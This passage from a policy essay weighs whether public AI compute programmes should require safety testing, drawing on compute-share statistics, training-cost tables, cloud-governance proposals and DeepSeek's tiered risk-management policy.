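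The argument that the public is owed information applies most widely among users of public compute, because it covers even companies that keep their models private. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that badly designed public compute programmes could entrench the concentration of the AI market. A duty to publish safety results would at least give the public something useful in return.

The argument that a team owes the public a report in return for subsidized compute is stronger for a closed model than for an open one, because researchers can remove an open model's refusals and test it themselves, but they depend on the company when the model is closed. Owing the public a report also doesn't justify delaying a release. The team could publish the results and the weights on the same day, or could reasonably argue that releasing the weights was already a fair return for the subsidy.

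Most proposals for regulating compute would miss small biology models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends excluding small-scale computing from such rules, which protects privacy and spares ordinary users. But the imaginary virus model from the three-project example would cost only about $3,100 to train. To address this, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later repealed, set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Even the largest protein model trained on Isambard-AI used only about a seventeenth of that.

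A public programme can identify teams that plan to use virus data by asking when they apply, provided they answer honestly. Only a wider law could cover a team that trained the same model elsewhere.

### How much AI computing is public?

Public machines supply a small and shrinking share of the world's AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that industry's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Epoch AI found that total public capacity was growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, compared with 2.7 for private capacity. If those rates continued, a public share of 20% in 2025 would fall to 10% by 2027.

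Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China, so Europe's public programmes are competing for influence with very little computing power. JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine, has about 24,000 chips roughly as powerful as an H100, or about 0.1% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

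OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In about two and a half hours, all those chips could have supplied the 4.4 million chip-hours needed for the larger Apertus model.

A public programme can cover more than ownership figures suggest, because a state can also pay for time on private machines. NAIRR does something similar by giving researchers cloud credits from companies. A condition attached to the award would apply wherever the team trained its model. Even so, any plausible testing requirement on public compute would cover only a small part of AI development.

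### Would developers move to private machines?

A developer has a financial reason to leave a public programme if the gate costs it more than the free computing is worth. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the computing for some of the models discussed earlier would cost:

| Model | Price of private computing | Could the team pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary virus model, 1 billion parameters | $3,100 | Almost certainly |
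| University team's whole allocation, for a 7-billion-parameter model | $250,000 | Probably not |
| Imaginary general model, 400 billion parameters | $6.3 million | A well-funded company could |
| Larger Apertus model (2025) | $11 million | Difficult for universities |

Suppose a start-up expects to earn $4 million a month from services built on the general model. A 60-day test would cost it about $8 million in lost income, so it would do better to rent its own chips. A 30-day test would cost it about $4 million, so it would do better to stay on public compute. The choice also depends on how likely the start-up thinks its model is to fail the test, and on whether it can raise the money in time. No programme has yet run a full testing gate, so how developers would respond is unknown.

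Universities and non-profits are the least able to leave public compute, and they are also the most likely to publish their data and code. Companies that could afford their own computing would avoid the test, or would never have applied for public compute. A testing requirement at EuroHPC or NAIRR would have covered none of the leading Chinese open-weight models. Hess reported in August that the US federal review exempts American companies' open-weight models, so an American university could face a compulsory test while a company published a much stronger model without one.

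This is the most serious objection to using public compute. It is strong for small virus models, which are cheap to train anywhere, and weaker for a flagship such as EUROPA, whose award is valuable and whose developers hope to match the best models.

Governments could reach more developers through commercial cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using these companies to check whether their customers follow safety rules. They can already cut off a customer, but the US government would need new powers to make them stop a training run or a release. The approach would cover a start-up that left EuroHPC to rent commercial computing power. It would work less well for companies such as Google and Meta, which own their chips.

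A law for all frontier developers would go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that they notify the government before a very large training run and share their safety test results. It accepts that dangerous abilities would be a more direct trigger than compute, but notes that people often discover a model's abilities only after training or even deployment. MacCarthy would use access to the American market instead, and thinks this would give Washington more leverage in safety talks with China. Either approach fits the argument from irreversibility better than a rule for public compute, because it would also cover companies that publish weights trained on their own machines.

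*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls compute governance, or regulating AI through the computing it uses, unsuitable for a broad domestic system. One of its main concerns is that building controls into chips to inspect what people compute would put a government-mandated security weakness into all frontier AI hardware. A condition on a public award doesn't need such controls, because the computing centre can check its own logs and the developer has agreed to the terms in exchange for free computing time.

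### Can a public programme set an example?

Whittlestone and colleagues saw compute policy as a chance for Britain to lead other countries. Hedlin similarly argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. On this view, a testing requirement that covers few models could still be worthwhile if other developers copied it.

Public programmes are well placed to develop the tests because a public funder has less reason than a company to keep the methods secret. Developers who use other computers can already apply what the Apertus and Isambard-AI teams learned.

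There is much less evidence that companies will follow a public programme's example. DeepSeek's new policy is an interesting case because it has many of the same features as a testing gate. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers:

- Models weaker than the strongest open-weight models in a dangerous ability can go out after the ordinary safety tests.
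- Models that match or beat the strongest open-weight models, but not the closed frontier, need approval from an internal committee.
- Models at or beyond the frontier also need the committee's approval, and the company must show a sufficient safety margin.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are almost the same four risks as in the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests that public rules can influence a company outside Europe, though DeepSeek may have been responding to a law rather than following an example, because the EU's rules also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. DeepSeek's committee will consist mainly of its own staff, and Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

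A programme that tested models and reported the results, but could not block releases, could still improve the tests. Companies might be more willing to copy such a programme than a rule that let an official stop them from publishing.
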